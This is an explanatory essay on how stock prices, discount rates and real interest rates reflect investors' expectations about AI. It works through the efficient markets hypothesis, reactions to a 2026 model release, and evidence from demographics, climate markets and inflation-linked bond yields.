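# How well financial markets price long-run AI developments

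## What it means for a market to price AI correctly

The price of a share or a bond depends on payments that may lie many years ahead, so it contains a forecast. If artificial intelligence (AI) is going to change the economy a great deal over the coming decades, prices should reflect that well before most people notice the change at work. Some economists take calm prices as evidence that nothing drastic is coming, since investors lose money when they get the future wrong. Others suspect that most investors don't understand AI, which would make prices poor evidence. The efficient markets hypothesis underlies this dispute. It is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market with that information after allowing for risk.

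### Nvidia, CoreWeave and the arrival of AGI

One week in September 2026 gives a feel for how hard the prices are to read. On Thursday the 3rd OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported the company's view that Astra probably marks the onset of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On Sunday Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Monday was a holiday. On Tuesday, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI developers, rose 15%. (The 15% looks like a reading from partway through the day. Walen (2026), in *CoreWeave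 (NASDAQ:CRWV) Shares Up 11.7%*, has the stock starting from $89.36, touching $104.59 and ending at $99.83.)

Maybe investors didn't believe Huang, and they had some reason not to. OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. By Roytburg's count, Huang had declared it twice before, and Nvidia's stock slipped 0.3% after the previous declaration, in March. Even OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, though its president, Greg Brockman, personally thought "we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

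Or maybe investors had already believed it for a while. In that case AGI was already *priced in*, and the announcement moved the price little because they expected it. Press coverage of Astra began on 1 September, five days before Huang's post. Two weeks earlier Nvidia had reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% in a year. Anyone buying the stock then was already paying for a lot of future AI.

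A third reading is that the gains went to other firms. Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg to look at SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave, the companies that depend most on OpenAI. All three rose. Astra had put OpenAI in the lead for the first time in about a year, and CoreWeave has a $22.4 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing. Luria added that traders sell Nvidia shares to pay for CoreWeave shares. If so, good news about AI could have pushed Nvidia down.

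The timing makes it hard to credit Astra for CoreWeave's jump. OpenAI launched the model at 2 p.m. New York time on Thursday, while the stock exchanges were open, and they were open all day Friday too. If Astra made CoreWeave worth a tenth more, it's odd that the stock didn't jump until Tuesday. Walen lists other events on Tuesday, including a more favorable view of Oracle from the bank Morgan Stanley and an endorsement of CoreWeave by the television commentator Jim Cramer. The German market report *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026) found no single new company deal behind the rise. One day's closing prices can't show whether investors were slow to work out what Astra meant for CoreWeave or Astra wasn't the main cause.

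### What a price change measures

A share of stock is a small piece of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on whatever is left, this year and every later year, after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes, but the amount isn't guaranteed. A bond is a tradable piece of a loan to a company or government, which promises to make fixed payments on fixed dates. If a company does extremely well, its shares therefore become worth far more, while its bonds gain value only to the extent that repayment becomes more certain.

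The same rule gives the value of both. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, put the modern theory in five words: "price equals expected discounted payoff". "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. "Discounted" means marked down for the wait. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $105 due next year is worth $100 now. A price can thus move because investors change their minds about future payments, or because the discount rate moves. (That second channel offers yet another account of Nvidia's fall. The economist Basil Halperin pointed out to Roytburg that if AI raises growth it also raises interest rates, which shrinks the present value of future profits.)

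Now suppose a chip company will be worth $200 a share if an AI model due next month works, and $50 if it doesn't. Ignore discounting over so short a wait. Investors who put the chance of success at 60% will pay

0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $50 = $140.

If the model works, the share price rises to $200 and shareholders earn 43%. If investors had been 95% sure of success, they would have paid $192.50 beforehand, and the same success would have earned them about 4%. The returns differ only because investors had different expectations the day before, since the technology and the final price are the same in both cases.

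This is why Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Efficient Capital Markets* holds that tomorrow's price should change only if investors' expectations change. A price change measures surprise, so even a good model can lower a price if investors had expected a better one. Price changes are therefore a bad guide to how much AI progress investors expect in total. Nvidia's 2% fall is about as consistent with investors who think AGI is a century away as with investors who had expected it that week.

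To find out what investors expect in total, one has to infer the beliefs that would justify the *level* of prices. This requires a theory of what prices ought to be.

### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The standard definition of an efficient market comes from the economist Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Fama then sorted the evidence by which information each test covered.

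- The weak form covers past prices. If it holds, nobody can make excess profits by studying the chart of Nvidia's stock.
- The semi-strong form covers everything public: company accounts, model releases, benchmark scores, research papers. If it holds, reading OpenAI's launch materials an hour after everyone else is worth nothing to a trader.
- The strong form covers private information as well. If it holds, even an OpenAI employee who had used Astra in August could not have expected to profit by trading on it.

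"Fully reflect" is vague, as Fama was quick to admit, so the 1970 paper gave it a mathematical version. Write Φ for the information in question, r for the return on a stock over the next period, and E(r | Φ) for the return that investors who know Φ should expect, given the stock's risk. The unexpected part of the return is

z = r − E(r | Φ),

and efficiency requires that E(z | Φ) = 0. In words: an investor who knows Φ will still be surprised, often badly, but has no way of knowing whether the surprise will be pleasant. An efficient market can therefore be wrong about AI. If the best reading of the evidence in 2015 was that language models would go nowhere, then a price that ignored them in 2015 was efficient, however silly it looks now.

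Fama concluded in his 1970 survey that the weak and semi-strong forms held up well, with only limited evidence against the strong form, though he never expected the full hypothesis to be literally true. In the sequel, *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) called the extreme version "surely false" because gathering information and trading on it cost money. The more sensible version is that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on any more of it would cost more than it earns. Fama also accepted that company insiders know things that prices do not fully reflect.

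The semi-strong form of market efficiency is the most relevant to AI, because much of the relevant evidence is public and the hard part is interpreting it. Fama argued that disagreement among investors implies inefficiency only if some of them can consistently evaluate the available information better than market prices reflect it. An AI researcher who thinks the market is badly wrong about AI is therefore claiming to be able to do this. The claim might be true, but disagreeing with the market doesn't establish it.

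### Why nobody can test efficiency on its own

Suppose a basket of AI stocks returns 20% a year for ten years, while the market returns 10%. An investment of $100 would grow to about $619 in the basket and $259 in the market. That difference alone wouldn't prove that investors underrated AI at the start.

If AI stocks return 20% a year, the market might have priced them too low at the start. But AI stocks are risky, and investors demand extra return for carrying risk. If 12% a year was a fair return for that risk, the other 8 percentage points suggest a mispricing, but if 20% was fair, the original prices were correct. No one can observe the fair return directly, and estimates of it depend on a model of how investors price risk, which could be wrong.

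Any test of whether prices are right also tests a theory of what the right price is, so if the test fails, either the prices or the theory could be wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Fama considered it a more serious obstacle than vagueness about information and trading costs, and thought it would probably always prevent precise conclusions about how efficient a market is.

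A decade of poor returns also doesn't prove that investors had been too optimistic. A stock that tends to rise when everything else falls acts as insurance, and people buy insurance even though they expect to lose money on it on average. Fama noted that the fair expected return on such a stock can be negative.

Looking at very short periods partly avoids this problem. The gap between 12% and 20% a year is about 0.03 percentage points per trading day, so disagreement about risk can't explain CoreWeave's 11.7% move. This is why event studies are useful. They measure how prices move in a set window around dated news, compared with how they would otherwise have moved. Fama thought event studies gave the most direct evidence on efficiency, and found that this evidence mostly supported it. But they are much better at detecting some kinds of pricing error than others.

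### Slow, noisy and biased prices

People who say that markets misprice AI can mean at least three things, and they often slide from one to another.

They can mean that prices are slow, taking days or weeks to reach the level they should have reached within minutes of the news. CoreWeave's price move on Tuesday would be an example, if Astra really caused it. The sign of slowness is drift, where the price keeps climbing after good news and a trader who buys late still profits.

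People who say that markets misprice AI can mean that prices are noisy, with unpredictable errors in both directions that average out to zero. They can also mean that prices are biased, with errors that tend to go in one direction and so don't average out. Suppose a stock starts at a correct price of $100, and then four pieces of AI news come out.

| | Correct move | Noisy market | Biased market |
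| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News 1 | +$4 | +$7 | +$1 |
| News 2 | −$2 | −$4 | −$5 |
| News 3 | +$6 | +$3 | +$3 |
| News 4 | $0 | +$2 | −$3 |
| Final price | $108 | $108 | $96 |

In the noisy market, every price move is off by $2 or $3, but the stock still finishes at the correct price. In the biased market, every move is $3 too low, so the stock finishes $12 short. Someone who plans to hold the stock for ten years can mostly ignore the noise, but the bias matters to them and to anyone hoping to infer a long-run forecast from the price.

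Erratic reactions to AI news therefore do not show that a market underrates AI. Random error and bias are also hard to tell apart in practice, because random errors cancel out only over many events. If the typical random error is $3 and the bias is $1, it takes about 36 separate pieces of news for the average error to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for distinguishing it from chance. There are not that many major AI releases whose date and content are clear enough to study.

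Some old evidence suggests that noise accounts for only a small part of daily price moves. If prices overshoot and then come back, daily moves partly cancel, so over several months the price moves less than its daily swings would imply. Fama describes a 1986 study by Kenneth French and Richard Roll that applied this idea to shares listed in New York. For the average stock, at most 11.7% of the daily variance came from moves that later reversed, and about 4% after correcting for the gap between buying and selling quotes. The study covers ordinary companies several decades ago, so it may be a weak guide to CoreWeave.

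Bias can go undetected for much longer. The economists Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers pointed out in the 1980s that a price could move far from true value and return so slowly that short-run tests would miss it. If a stock is 30% too expensive and the gap shrinks by a thousandth each day, the first day's correction is 0.03% of the stock's value, too small to notice among ordinary daily moves, and half the error remains nearly three years later. Tests over longer horizons should detect this, but there are few long periods to test. Fama recounts that returns over three to five years did show the expected reversals in data for 1926 to 1985, but that the strong pattern disappeared when the years before 1941 were left out. Even a solid reversal could reflect sensible changes in the return investors require, which is the joint hypothesis problem again.

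Tests over short windows work well for catching slow reactions, but they are nearly useless for detecting a bias that builds up over years. This is a problem for AI because most critics of the market have a lasting bias in mind.

### Whose knowledge is in the price?

Those critics usually explain the lean by saying that too few investors understand AI well enough to judge what it will do, so prices end up as an average of guesses by people who don't. Roytburg reads the Astra episode in roughly this way, with prices reflecting the expectations of the general public and not those of the AI enthusiasts on X.

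The usual view is that prices can be right even if only some investors are informed, provided they have money to trade, and Fama thought "sufficient numbers" of them might be enough. According to Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama efficient markets and the Nobel Prize*, traders who see favorable information that the price doesn't yet reflect will compete to buy, pushing the price up until it fully reflects that information.

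## How an event decades away can move a stock price today

Competition among traders can make today's stock price reflect profits from the 2040s only if someone is willing to pay for those profits now. It isn't obvious why anyone would, since most people who buy a stock this year will sell it long before then.

They pay because they expect the next buyer to pay. Take a stock that will hand its owner $3 next year and will then sell for $104. An investor who wants to earn 7% a year will give ($3 + $104)/1.07 = $100 for it today. The $104 comes from a buyer who does the same sum a year later, using the following year's payout and resale price, and that resale price comes from yet another buyer. Substituting each sum into the one before it gets rid of the resale prices and leaves only the payouts:

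P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

A stock's price can be written as P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + …, where P is today's price, D₁ is the payout one year from now, D₂ is the payout in two years, and r is the discount rate. An investor who plans to hold Nvidia for six months therefore has a stake in its profits in 2045, as long as later buyers will care about those profits. This section assumes for now that they will.

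### How much of the price lies beyond year 10

If payouts grow at a steady rate g, each term in the sum equals the previous one times (1 + g)/(1 + r). The whole series then adds up to

P = D/(r − g),

where D is next year's payout. (The discount rate has to be larger than the growth rate, or the sum is infinite.) A payout of $3, a discount rate of 7% and growth of 4% give $3/0.03, which is $100 again.

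The payouts after year T form the same series with a late start. Each one is worth ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T times its counterpart in the full series, so the share of today's price that comes from after year T is also

((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T.

For the $100 stock, about 75% of the value lies beyond year 10 and 57% beyond year 20. The buyer is paying only $25 for the next ten years. How far out the value lies depends on the gap between r and g:

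| Discount rate | Growth | Price, if next payout is $3 | Share beyond year 10 | Share beyond year 20 | Share beyond year 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 4% | $60 | 63% | 39% | 24% |
| 7% | 4% | $100 | 75% | 57% | 43% |
| 7% | 5% | $150 | 83% | 69% | 57% |

Suppose AI will permanently raise the $100 company's profits and payouts by 20% after year 15. Those later years make up about 65% of the price, so the stock should rise by 20% of 65%, or about 13%, on the day investors become sure of the increase. If the increase comes after year 30 instead, the stock should still rise by 8.5%. Distant events can therefore have a meaningful effect on today's price even after discounting, at least when their effects last.

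But investors will become sure gradually, through news such as model releases and benchmark scores. If one piece of news makes the jump in profits 5 percentage points more likely, the price should rise by 5% of 13%, or about 0.65%. If investors were already certain of the jump and the news leads them to expect it in year 15 instead of year 20, the price should rise by about 1.6%.

A stock whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 30% has a daily standard deviation of about 1.9%, so the 0.65% is around a third of a typical day's move. The price could respond to news about 2041 immediately, fully and correctly, and the day would still look uneventful on a chart. Averaging over many such days makes the response easier to detect, if there are enough of them. Short-term price moves can therefore reflect news about the long run, even when the effect is too small to see among the usual fluctuations.

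By the same arithmetic, large moves look suspicious. For the example company's stock to rise 11.7%, as CoreWeave's did, the probability of the jump in profits would have to increase by 90 percentage points in one day. CoreWeave depends much more heavily on AI, so its rise would require a smaller change in probability, but probably still a large one.

### Why faster growth can lower stock prices

The calculations so far hold the discount rate at 7%. If it rises to 7.5%, the $100 stock falls to $3/0.035, or about $86, a loss of 14%. If AI brings both the higher profits after year 15 and the higher discount rate, the stock falls to about $96, even though investors expect the company to earn more.

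The steady-growth formula may exaggerate this somewhat. In *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2025) estimated how strongly the US stock market responds when investors discount the future more heavily, with expected growth and risk unchanged. Their estimate, which they regard as a likely lower bound, implies that prices fall roughly 20% for each percentage point added to the discount rate, so a half-point rise would lower prices by about 10%.

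Two analysts who forecast the same future AI profits can still disagree about whether a stock is cheap, because a small difference in the discount rate has a large effect on estimated fair value. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026), in *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices*, showed that estimates of how far prices stray from fundamental value depend almost entirely on the forecast of long-run returns.

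AI that speeds up growth would probably raise the discount rate. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. The size of the increase depends on the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people shift their spending between years when interest rates change. In the simplest models, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by one percentage point divided by the elasticity.

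Take the $100 stock again, and let AI raise expected growth from 4% to 5%, for the company and the economy alike.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, people strongly prefer steady spending, and the discount rate rises by two points, to 9%. The price falls to $3/0.04 = $75.
- With an elasticity of 2, the discount rate rises by only half a point, to 7.5%. The price climbs to $3/0.025 = $120.

Faster growth lowers stock prices if the elasticity is below one and raises them if it is above one. At exactly one, the two effects cancel.

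Economists disagree about whether the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above or below one. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) note that macroeconomists often assume a value below one, while finance researchers typically assume a value above it. They cite an estimate of 0.1, based on the behavior of mortgage borrowers. At that value, stocks would fall sharply on news of faster growth. (The paper states the general condition backwards, but this example is correct.) Their own regressions of real interest rates on growth forecasts give an average result that corresponds to an elasticity of nearly 2, which would imply that stocks rise instead, though they put little weight on any particular estimate.

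Gormsen and Lazarus looked at the net effect more directly, using long-run professional forecasts to separate interest-rate changes caused by growth expectations from those with other causes. In US data, stock returns had only a small and statistically insignificant relation to the growth-driven part, which is roughly what one would see if higher profits and higher discount rates canceled out. But growth forecasts for rich countries move by small amounts, whereas Chow and colleagues define the benign version of transformative AI as technology that pushes world growth above 30% a year. I doubt anyone can say whether the two effects would still cancel out at that scale.

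### Who collects the profits

In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a 2023 online appendix, Chow and colleagues call the attempt "simply futile" and give four reasons. One is the discount rate, and the other three concern whether shareholders would get the money at all.

Most importantly, in their view, AI might kill everyone, which would make every stock worthless. Even a 0.5% chance each year that all payouts stop forever has almost the same effect on the formula as adding half a percentage point to the discount rate, and lowers the price of the $100 stock by about 15%. An investor who expects AI to be extremely powerful but is unsure whether it will be safe could pay the same price for stocks as someone who has never thought about AI.

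Even if AI goes well, its makers may not keep the profits. OpenAI at that time capped what its investors could earn, and Chow and colleagues thought it plausible that a government would try to nationalize a company that had developed transformative AI. If rivals can build similar models, competition could also push prices down until profits return to normal, leaving the gains to customers. History gives this some support. Long records from many countries show that shareholders in fast-growing economies have not reliably done better than those in slow-growing ones, according to The Evidence-Based Investor, an investing website.

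The gains may also go to companies whose shares ordinary investors can't buy. When Chow and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had no listed shares, so a market that expected it to transform the economy within a year might not have shown this in any stock index. This objection weakens when a leading lab lists its shares, and even a private lab can have listed owners. One reader of Chow and colleagues' appendix calculated that Microsoft's upcoming $10 billion investment in OpenAI could add $1 trillion, or 60%, to Microsoft's value. The reader multiplied the rumored cap on Microsoft's income from the deal, $105 billion, by ten, because Microsoft traded at ten times its yearly revenue. Another reader pointed out that investors pay ten times revenue for revenue they expect to recur every year, and the $105 billion was a total. It was therefore worth at most $105 billion, or about 6% of Microsoft's value.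 The stock rose about 1% when Microsoft confirmed the investment, which was within its normal daily range.

Other listed companies would lose from AI, and a broad index includes them too. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving that household 25% poorer. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, a Federal Reserve economist.) In the paper's main example, AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so other companies' dividends grow by only 20% while the economy grows by 50%.

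In Chen's model, AI stocks are also expensive because they pay off when the household has lost income to AI, so the household buys them as insurance. If the breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI stocks trade at roughly twice the price per dollar of dividends that other stocks do. No one has shown that real investors think this way. If they do, high AI stock prices partly reflect fear of AI, and treating them as a forecast of average profits would overstate the profits investors expect.

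### Chip stocks against the rest of the market

Another reader of the appendix accepted most of these points but thought the conclusion went too far. AI's effect on stocks in general may be ambiguous, but chipmakers should do better than the average company if investors come to expect rapid AI progress. Chipmakers are also mostly publicly traded, and new private competitors would find it hard to displace them. So it makes sense to look at the price of semiconductor stocks relative to other stocks.

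The earlier example shows why this helps. If the discount rate rises to 7.5% for everyone and only a chipmaker gets the 20% higher profits after year 15, the chipmaker falls from $100 to $96 and an ordinary company falls from $100 to $86. The chipmaker has gained 12% relative to the ordinary company, although anyone watching only its price would conclude that the news was bad. The higher discount rate lowers both prices, so comparing them removes most of its effect.

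A change in the discount rate completely cancels out when comparing two stocks only if both are equally sensitive to it. A company whose payouts grow at 5% gets more of its value from the distant future than one whose payouts grow at 4%. When the discount rate rises from 7% to 7.5%, the first loses 20% of its value and the second loses 14%. If chipmakers are like the faster-growing company, a rise in the discount rate can lower their relative price even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Gormsen and Lazarus found large differences in this sensitivity between real companies, so a careful comparison has to adjust for them.

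We also can't observe what Nvidia would be worth if nobody expected advanced AI. When the company was worth $400 billion, a commenter on another copy of the appendix pointed out that this figure doesn't show how much of the value is a bet on an AI boom. Relative prices are therefore better evidence that investors have become more optimistic about AI than of how optimistic they are. They are also less useful for telling whether investors expect an AI boom that makes chipmakers rich or one that transforms the whole economy. Subject to those limits, the reader's objection seems right, and "futile" seems too strong.

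### Do investors look that far ahead?

So far, we have assumed that every buyer in the chain considers all future payouts, but real investors may not. They could forecast profits for five years, assume a typical growth rate after that, and arrive at a price of $100. About 75% of that price would still come from payouts after year 10, but the price would contain almost no information about what will happen then. High valuations for long-lived companies are therefore not evidence that investors have thought about the 2040s.

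Testing how far ahead investors look requires a shock to profits that is visible many years in advance, such as a change in the number of births. If an unusually large number of children are born in 2004, demand for school buses will almost certainly rise around 2010. Investors who look far ahead will bid up the stocks of school bus makers in 2004, while investors who look only five years ahead will do so in 2005. In the second case, the stocks will earn an abnormal return in 2005 that could have been predicted from birth records.

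DellaVigna and Pollet (2007), in *Demographics and Industry Returns*, tested this on 48 US industries, including toys, beer and nursing homes. They forecast the size of each age group from births, deaths and migration, and used household surveys to estimate how much people of each age spend on each product. They then combined the two to forecast demand for each industry, using only information that investors had at the time. Their main analysis covers 1974 to 2003 and the 20 industries in which demand depended most on the age of the population.

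Demand growth five to ten years ahead predicted stock returns, but growth over the next five years did not. An extra percentage point of yearly growth in the later period, a large difference of nearly two standard deviations, predicted an abnormal return about 8.9 points higher in the *coming* year. When DellaVigna and Pollet looked at each future year separately, the effect was strongest for demand seven years away and was no longer significant at nine. They interpret this as the limit of how far ahead investors look, with nearer demand already in the price and more distant demand not yet noticed.

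An investor could have earned about 6% a year, after adjusting for risk, by buying the industries with the best long-run demographic prospects and betting against those with the worst. Professional forecasts also had a short horizon. In 1990, 96% of the companies in a large database of analysts' forecasts had at least one earnings forecast for two years ahead, but fewer than 10% had one for five years ahead, the longest horizon the database recorded.

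The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Demographics change slowly, so thirty years of data contain few independent episodes. Controlling for shocks common to all industries in a given year reduces the main estimate to 6.9 points and makes it only marginally significant. Over the longer period from 1939 to 2003, the portfolio earned about 4% a year, which could be chance. DellaVigna and Pollet also can't rule out that the returns were a reward for an unmeasured risk, though it would be strange for a risk to affect demand seven years ahead but not three.

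If investors treat AI the way they seem to have treated birth rates, then until about year 8 the example company's stock price would not reflect the 20% jump in profits due after year 15. The price would then rise by around 16% as the jump came within seven years, which is more than 13% because the jump would be closer by then. Before about year 8, news about the jump would hardly move the price, and the pricing errors would all be in the same direction, a bias that short-window tests tend to miss.

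AI is harder to forecast than demographics, because the AI systems of 2041 can't be counted today the way newborns can. Investors who neglect demographics are ignoring an accurate forecast, but they might reasonably doubt that accurate forecasts of AI in 2041 exist. They are less likely to overlook AI through simple inattention, since it is in the news every day. Even so, an investor can follow every model release and still forecast profits only five years ahead.

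### Droughts, weather and two-year dividends

Climate change is in some ways a closer parallel to AI, because investors have to rely on technical experts and have little past experience to go on. Hong, Li and Xu (2018), in *Climate Risks and Market Efficiency*, ranked 31 countries each year by their long-term trend toward drought. Food companies in countries with worsening trends went on to have poor profit growth. Their stock returns were also poor, which means their prices had been too high. In a working version of the study, a portfolio that bet against food companies in drought-stricken countries and bought those elsewhere earned 9.2% a year from 1985 to 2015.

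The mispricing was larger in countries with little history of drought before the 1980s, which suggests that markets may also misprice AI, since it has no close precedent. But as Baolian Wang's discussion of *Climate Risks and Market Efficiency* pointed out, 31 countries is a small sample and drought trends persist for years, so the data again contain fewer independent observations than they seem to. The droughts were also already under way, so if investors did underreact, it was to something much nearer than an event 10 to 30 years away.

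Traders who bet directly on the weather did much better. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, they can buy contracts that pay $20 for every "cooling degree day" in a given city and month. A day that averages 85°F counts as 20 of these, because it is 20 degrees above the 65°F baseline. In *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate*, Schlenker and Taylor (2019) collected the prices of these contracts, and of similar ones for cold weather, for eight US cities from 2001 to 2020. They used prices from several weeks before each month began, when weather forecasts are useless and traders can only go by the expected climate.

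Those prices implied steady warming, at about the rate climate models predicted. Across cities and months, they followed the models more closely than they did past temperatures at the local weather stations. Traders also seem to have kept up with new research. Contracts for February in the northeastern US came to imply colder weather, in line with recent work on Arctic air that the older models didn't include.

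So a market can absorb slow, technical and politically disputed science. But BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* noted that the prices came from only 10 to 30 days in advance. A trader who ignored global warming would have lost money within weeks, and again the next month, while someone who misjudges AI's effect on profits in 2045 gets no such correction. The study supports the idea that prices will track AI's effects as they happen, but it offers very little evidence on whether prices anticipate them by decades. Assets that last as long as the risk does provide better evidence. Schlenker and Taylor cite research finding that house prices and municipal bonds already reflect rising sea levels, and that farmland prices reflect expected climate change, so at least some buyers look decades ahead when the threat is to a particular house.

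Ideally, we could look up the price investors would pay today for the dividends of 2045 alone. Such contracts, called *dividend strips*, exist for nearer years. The whole stock market is worth the sum of its strips, one for each future year. In *On the Timing and Pricing of Dividends*, van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen (2010) used derivatives to calculate the prices of short-dated strips and found that these strips had earned higher returns than the whole market.

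If so, the more distant dividends must have earned less than the whole market. A low return means investors paid a lot for an asset relative to what it later delivered, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if investors undervalued the distant future across the board. However, Golez and Jackwerth (2023) describe the evidence as still debated, and the original estimates cover strips with maturities of about two years, from 1996 to 2009.

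Two years is far too short to show whether a stock's price reflects AI's long-run effects. In the $100 stock, the first two payouts are worth about $5.50. Subtracting them gives the combined price of all payouts from year 3 onward, but doesn't separate year 3 from year 30. Investors could pay a generous price for those later payouts without having any view about how AI will affect them.

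## What real interest rates say about expected AI growth

Government bonds avoid most of the problems with stocks. The US Treasury owes its lenders the same amounts whichever company wins the AI race, so the price of its bonds depends mainly on how heavily investors discount the future. Payments on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) rise with consumer prices, so the yields on these bonds are a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return a buyer locks in by paying today's price and holding the bond until it matures, so the yield rises when the price falls.

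In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that low long-term real interest rates showed investors did not expect transformative AI soon. They reasoned that these rates would be high if investors expected it within 30 years, whether investors thought AI would make everyone rich or kill everyone.

### Expecting to be rich, or dead

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect to die soon and have no heirs have no reason to save. If most people come to expect either outcome, the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to save again.

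To turn this into a number, ask what would persuade a person to save one more dollar for a year. The interest has to make up for several things:

- Impatience. People prefer to have things now, by an amount ρ each year.
- The chance of not being around to spend the money. Call the yearly risk of extinction δ.
- Getting richer. An extra dollar means less to someone who already has plenty. If spending grows by g, the extra dollar loses about γg of its value, where γ measures how quickly the value of money falls as people get richer. (It is one divided by the elasticity of substitution from the previous section.)

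Uncertainty works the other way. People put some money aside in case next year turns out badly, so they accept a lower rate. If σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, the full equation is

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + δ.

The σ term comes from averaging over good and bad years. In the model, an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to a person who spends C. If growth in C, measured as the change in its logarithm, follows a bell curve, then an extra dollar next year is worth on average e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²) times as much as one this year. Saving breaks even when this number, discounted for ρ and δ and increased by the interest earned, equals 1. Taking logarithms gives the equation. Chow and colleagues use the same formula in the academic paper that grew out of the post, with extinction risk included in ρ.

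Here are the real rates it gives with 1% impatience, a σ of 2% and no extinction risk:

| γ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 20.9% |

A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds one percentage point to every entry. At the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues use to define benign transformative AI, the rate with γ = 1 would be 31%. No real rate in their data exceeded 5%.

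Ordinary year-to-year swings in growth hardly affect the real interest rate. With γ = 1, they lower it by 0.02 percentage points, and σ would have to be about 40% to cancel the effect of growth rising from 2% to 10%. Uncertainty about whether AI will speed up growth at all matters much more, because an error in the growth rate repeats every year and compounds over the life of a 30-year bond.

### Do real rates follow growth?

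The 2023 post compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada where data existed. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Most earlier research had found at best a modest relationship, but it mostly had to estimate real rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary yields, and it often estimated expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. Chow and colleagues illustrate the error this can cause with September 2023, when US inflation over the past year was 3.7% but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. Using past inflation makes the estimated real rate one percentage point too low.

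The post's scatter plots are weak evidence on their own, as its authors acknowledged. A 20-year period starting in 1999 and another starting in 2000 share 19 years, so dozens of points may amount to only two or three separate observations. Real rates and growth also both drifted down in rich countries for decades, so they would look related even if neither affected the other.

The academic paper uses professional forecasts of growth and inflation ten years ahead for 89 countries, and corrects yields for the risk that a government won't repay, to test whether rates rise with expected growth. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that the academic paper's June 2026 version finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. Studies of shorter-term rates had found a modest or even negative link. The maturity matters because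 a central bank that raises short-term rates slows the economy for a year or two. Over ten years or more that effect fades, and faster growth should lead to higher rates.

The size of the increase is less clear. Halperin's rule of thumb, as told to Roytburg, is that real rates rise by one point for each extra point of growth. The regressions on growth forecasts in the previous section imply only about half a point. By these estimates, investors who expected 10% growth would push rates up by four to eight points, which would be easy to notice. But the regressions are based on growth forecasts that moved by only a point or so, and they may not hold for a change that large.

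The evidence on extinction is even thinner because nobody has a record of how extinction risk changed over time. Chow and colleagues use evidence about individuals instead. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills at around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less, but it doesn't show that investors would recognize a risk to everyone and act on it. If people expected to survive a catastrophe, they should save more to get through it.

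### The 2023 conclusion

The 30-year real yield in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and averaged 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, which means the buyers agreed to lose purchasing power over the life of the bond.

Chow and colleagues estimated what yields should have been by putting a well-known AI forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra into a version of the equation. Cotra gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. If it arrived, there was a 15% chance that everyone would die and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30%. The model's 30-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI.

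The three-point gap exists because a dollar received after transformative AI is worth almost nothing in this model, since its owner is either dead or enormously rich. Lenders therefore want extra interest roughly equal to the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, which averages 3.3% in Cotra's estimates. For the same reason, the rate depends little on whether AI is friendly. Moving the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

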